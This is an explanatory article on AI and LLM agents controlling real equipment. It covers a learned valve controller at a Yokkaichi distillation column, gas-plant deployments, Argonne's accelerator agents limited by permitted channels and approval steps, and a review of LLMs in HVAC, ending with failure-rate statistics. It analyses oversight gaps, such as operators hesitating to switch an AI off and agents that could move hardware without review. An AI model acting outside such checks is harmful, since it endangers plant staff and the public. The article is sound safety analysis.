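Yokogawa (2022) and the chemical company JSR announced a trial in which AI controlled two valves on a distillation column at JSR's plant in Yokkaichi for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. The AI had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Operators had been setting the valves by hand because conventional controllers had not coped with the frequent disturbances caused by changes in the weather.

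The controller learned on a simulation of the plant through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for each result. Engineers then compared its decisions with past and live operating data, and asked whether the decisions satisfied veteran operators. Yokogawa's undated customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a stage in which operators typed the AI's proposed valve settings into the control system. The operators were the trust boundary until the AI's output began going to the valves without them.

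The plant kept its existing interlocks and safety system, and the companies planned in advance how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. None of Yokogawa's accounts describes a gate that checked each valve command. The main protection seems to have been these safety functions, along with operators who could switch the AI off.

Some of those operators hesitated to use the switch, which made their right to take over less useful. During the 35 days, one staff member received several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

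The staff also said that they could simply stop the AI and go back to normal operation, which for these two valves had meant an experienced person setting them by hand. Yokogawa lists no longer needing such people around the clock as a benefit, and a JSR manager mentioned a shortage of successors to the staff who keep plants safe. Unlike Google's local rules, this fallback gets weaker the longer the AI works well if operators rarely practise.

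Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI had controlled the column for almost a year, with no problems observed, while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. It also reported that the column used 40% less steam to hold its liquid level than under manual control. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, formally adopted the system, and the customer story describes it as a routine part of operations. The AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff would like to reach 2%.

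Yokogawa's accounts don't make clear how long any one version of the controller ran. The 2023 announcement emphasises that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The customer story describes a new, more stable version that started after a shutdown in April 2022. These accounts may both be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but a year split between two versions is weaker evidence for either one than a full year with a single version.

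### From a trial to a standard function

The same method now runs in a more dangerous setting. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its learned controllers were operating the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such units use an amine solution to remove carbon dioxide and highly poisonous hydrogen sulphide. Yokogawa calls the controllers "AI agents", but they are reinforcement-learning programs like the one in Yokkaichi, not LLMs.

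The company trained them on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit after another. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks remained fully intact. Early results showed 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use, about 5% lower electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement did not report how often operators had to take over or what happened when they did.

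A year later, learned control became part of an ordinary product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the learned controller runs inside the same field controller as the conventional loops and operators monitor it from their usual screens.

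This placement avoids a network link that could fail, but it also removes the obvious place for a gate. The same controller has to limit the AI's output after the AI produces it, and the SIS has to be outside that controller. Le Fil IA mentions more than 30,000 CENTUM systems deployed since 1975, which is the potential market for the new function rather than the number of plants using it.

Some plants leave more of the work to people. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* describes a cement plant in Muroran, Japan. Software from the automation company ABB runs the plant's calciner, kiln and cooler by combining model predictive control with AI. In the initial phase, the plant ran automatically more than 90% of the time, and manual interventions fell by about 80%. Operators presumably ran it the rest of the time, which would have kept them in practice.

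### LLM agents at an X-ray laboratory

The Advanced Photon Source, at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, which researchers use at experimental stations called beamlines. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how LLM agents work at the facility.

At one X-ray microscope, a user asked the agent for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary between two regions of a sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, calculated the coordinates of its centre and called a single scanning tool. Conventional software then issued the motor, shutter and detector commands, so the agent could have chosen the wrong place but could not have put the commands in the wrong order.

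Another program, BAIT MCP, passes agents' commands to a queue server, which performs one operation at a time. During a scan, the server rejects an agent's commands to move a motor, but the agent can still read measurements. The server can't block commands that bypass it, so a person or program that writes directly to the control system can still move the motor during the scan.

BAIT MCP also leaves human approval to the agent software. Du and colleagues warn that if the software has no approval step, the agent will move hardware without review. The laboratory has repeatedly replaced its agent software without changing the instrument-control code, but each replacement must include its own approval step.

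They therefore recommend a dedicated gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. It would let agents read a chosen set of values and write only to the channels that a particular task requires. Because the gateway is separate from the agent's computer, its restrictions would apply whichever model, tool or script was running there. The gateway would not stop other programs from moving the same motor. Preventing that would require a lock in the control system, shared by everyone who can send commands.

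The accelerator is harder to divide than the beamlines. It has a single control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it, so the laboratory cannot confine an agent's mistakes to one instrument. Agents there use Osprey, a platform for safety-critical control systems that several accelerators have adopted. They mostly read and analyze data. One agent set up and triggered a measurement to find out why the beam was moving 60 times a second. It found one magnet power supply with a much stronger disturbance than similar units, and the laboratory has scheduled an inspection.

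When an agent writes to the accelerator, Osprey checks the command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each. The laboratory currently allows agents to make changes only in well-defined measurement procedures. For example, an agent can choose the settings for a routine that varies the magnets to measure beam quality, and then start it, but the agent does not write the routine. Osprey can also let agents write setpoints and compose control logic. It does not yet resolve conflicts between agents that try to use the same equipment. This has caused no practical difficulty only because so few agents are allowed to write to the accelerator.

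Du and colleagues show that agents can do useful work under these restrictions. They give no error rates, running hours or counts of refused commands, so we can't tell from their account how often the restrictions were needed.

### LLMs in buildings

Heating and ventilation should be among the easier places to try an LLM, since room temperature changes slowly and a mistake usually causes discomfort rather than injury. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers judged 63 suitable only for research, three nearly ready for use, and none ready for industry to adopt.

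Almost half of the studies, 32, were about building energy models, where a mistake affects a simulation rather than real equipment. A few went further, including one in which a model itself set the heating and cooling targets in a real office, using heat maps of the room, sensor readings and comments from the people working there.

The review also explains why good test scores have not led to wider use. Further training raised one model's accuracy at diagnosing faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but only for air-handling units, and other equipment needed separate training. A multi-agent system gave different recommendations when the researchers ran it again.

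Neubauer and colleagues recommend trials in which people supervise the LLM on tasks such as cleaning up sensor names, answering operators' questions from manuals and advising alongside a conventional controller. They consider conventional methods better for fast control. Models have improved since March 2026, and some of these judgements may already be too cautious. But a better model does not make up for the lack of months-long operating records, which are missing even for offices, and owners of chemical plants have even less evidence to rely on.

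### Products announced in late 2026

Suppliers now use the word "agent" for products with very different powers. On 1 December, Emerson (2026) announced agents for its process simulation and refinery planning software. They help engineers interpret simulations and help planners prepare production plans and crude oil purchases. The announcement does not mention live control of equipment. A bad plan could still affect a refinery, so the trust boundary is at the planner's review.

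Schneider Electric (2026) announced a link between its automation software and Amazon's cloud a week earlier. Engineers will be able to use AI built with Amazon's tools in software blocks that run on the factory floor, while time-critical control stays local. An AI block might only watch for faults, or it might change setpoints, so a buyer has to ask what the block can write to.

None of these announcements or deployment accounts reports an accident caused by AI. That is mildly reassuring, but suppliers write announcements to attract customers and would probably leave out a near miss in which an interlock prevented an accident.

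### What carries over to hazardous plants

The best-documented deployments differ most in what happens when somebody switches the AI off:

| Facility | What the AI may change | What limits it | What takes over | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings | Constraints in the cloud and on site | Automatic local rules | At least nine months by August 2018 |
| Yokkaichi column | Two valves | Existing interlocks and safety system | Operators, by hand | Almost a year by March 2023, later routine |
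| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal | The plant's existing safety functions | Not reported | Not reported |
| Argonne accelerator | Settings in approved measurement procedures | Permitted channels with limits | Operators | Not reported |

The gradual introduction in Yokkaichi would suit a hazardous plant too. Having operators enter the AI's proposals themselves for some weeks costs little and shows where they disagree with it. However, this only tests the conditions that arise in that time, so engineers would have to use a simulator to test the failures they most fear.

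Relying on an operator to switch the AI off transfers less well to a hazardous plant. At the Yokkaichi column there was time for a phone call, but in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, a call could use up much of the 6.9 minutes between a reflux pump failure and the stop. A hazardous plant would need runtime assurance that takes over automatically.

Surprising behaviour is also more worrying in a hazardous plant. Google's AI surprised an operator by making colder water than usual in winter, which saved energy. Staff in Yokkaichi said they learned from valve movements that no human would have tried. But engineers base a hazard analysis on the ways they expect a plant to run, and they may never have considered an unfamiliar combination of valve positions. A malfunction is also harder to recognise when the AI often does strange things that turn out well. Owners can restrict the AI to combinations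 that engineers have analysed, but this gives up some of the savings.

Finally, a good operating record proves less about rare accidents than it seems to. If failures occur at random, a time T without one shows with 95% confidence, as in the tests of a hazard detector, that the failure rate is below about

3 / T

For the 35-day trial, this limit is 3/35 a day, or one failure every 12 days. A full year without failures lowers it to three a year. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't tell from the record alone. In a cooling system, a few failures a year may be tolerable if the local rules take over each time. Showing by experience alone that an AI causes a serious accident less than once in 1,000 years would require a hundred identical plants to run it for about 30 years without one.
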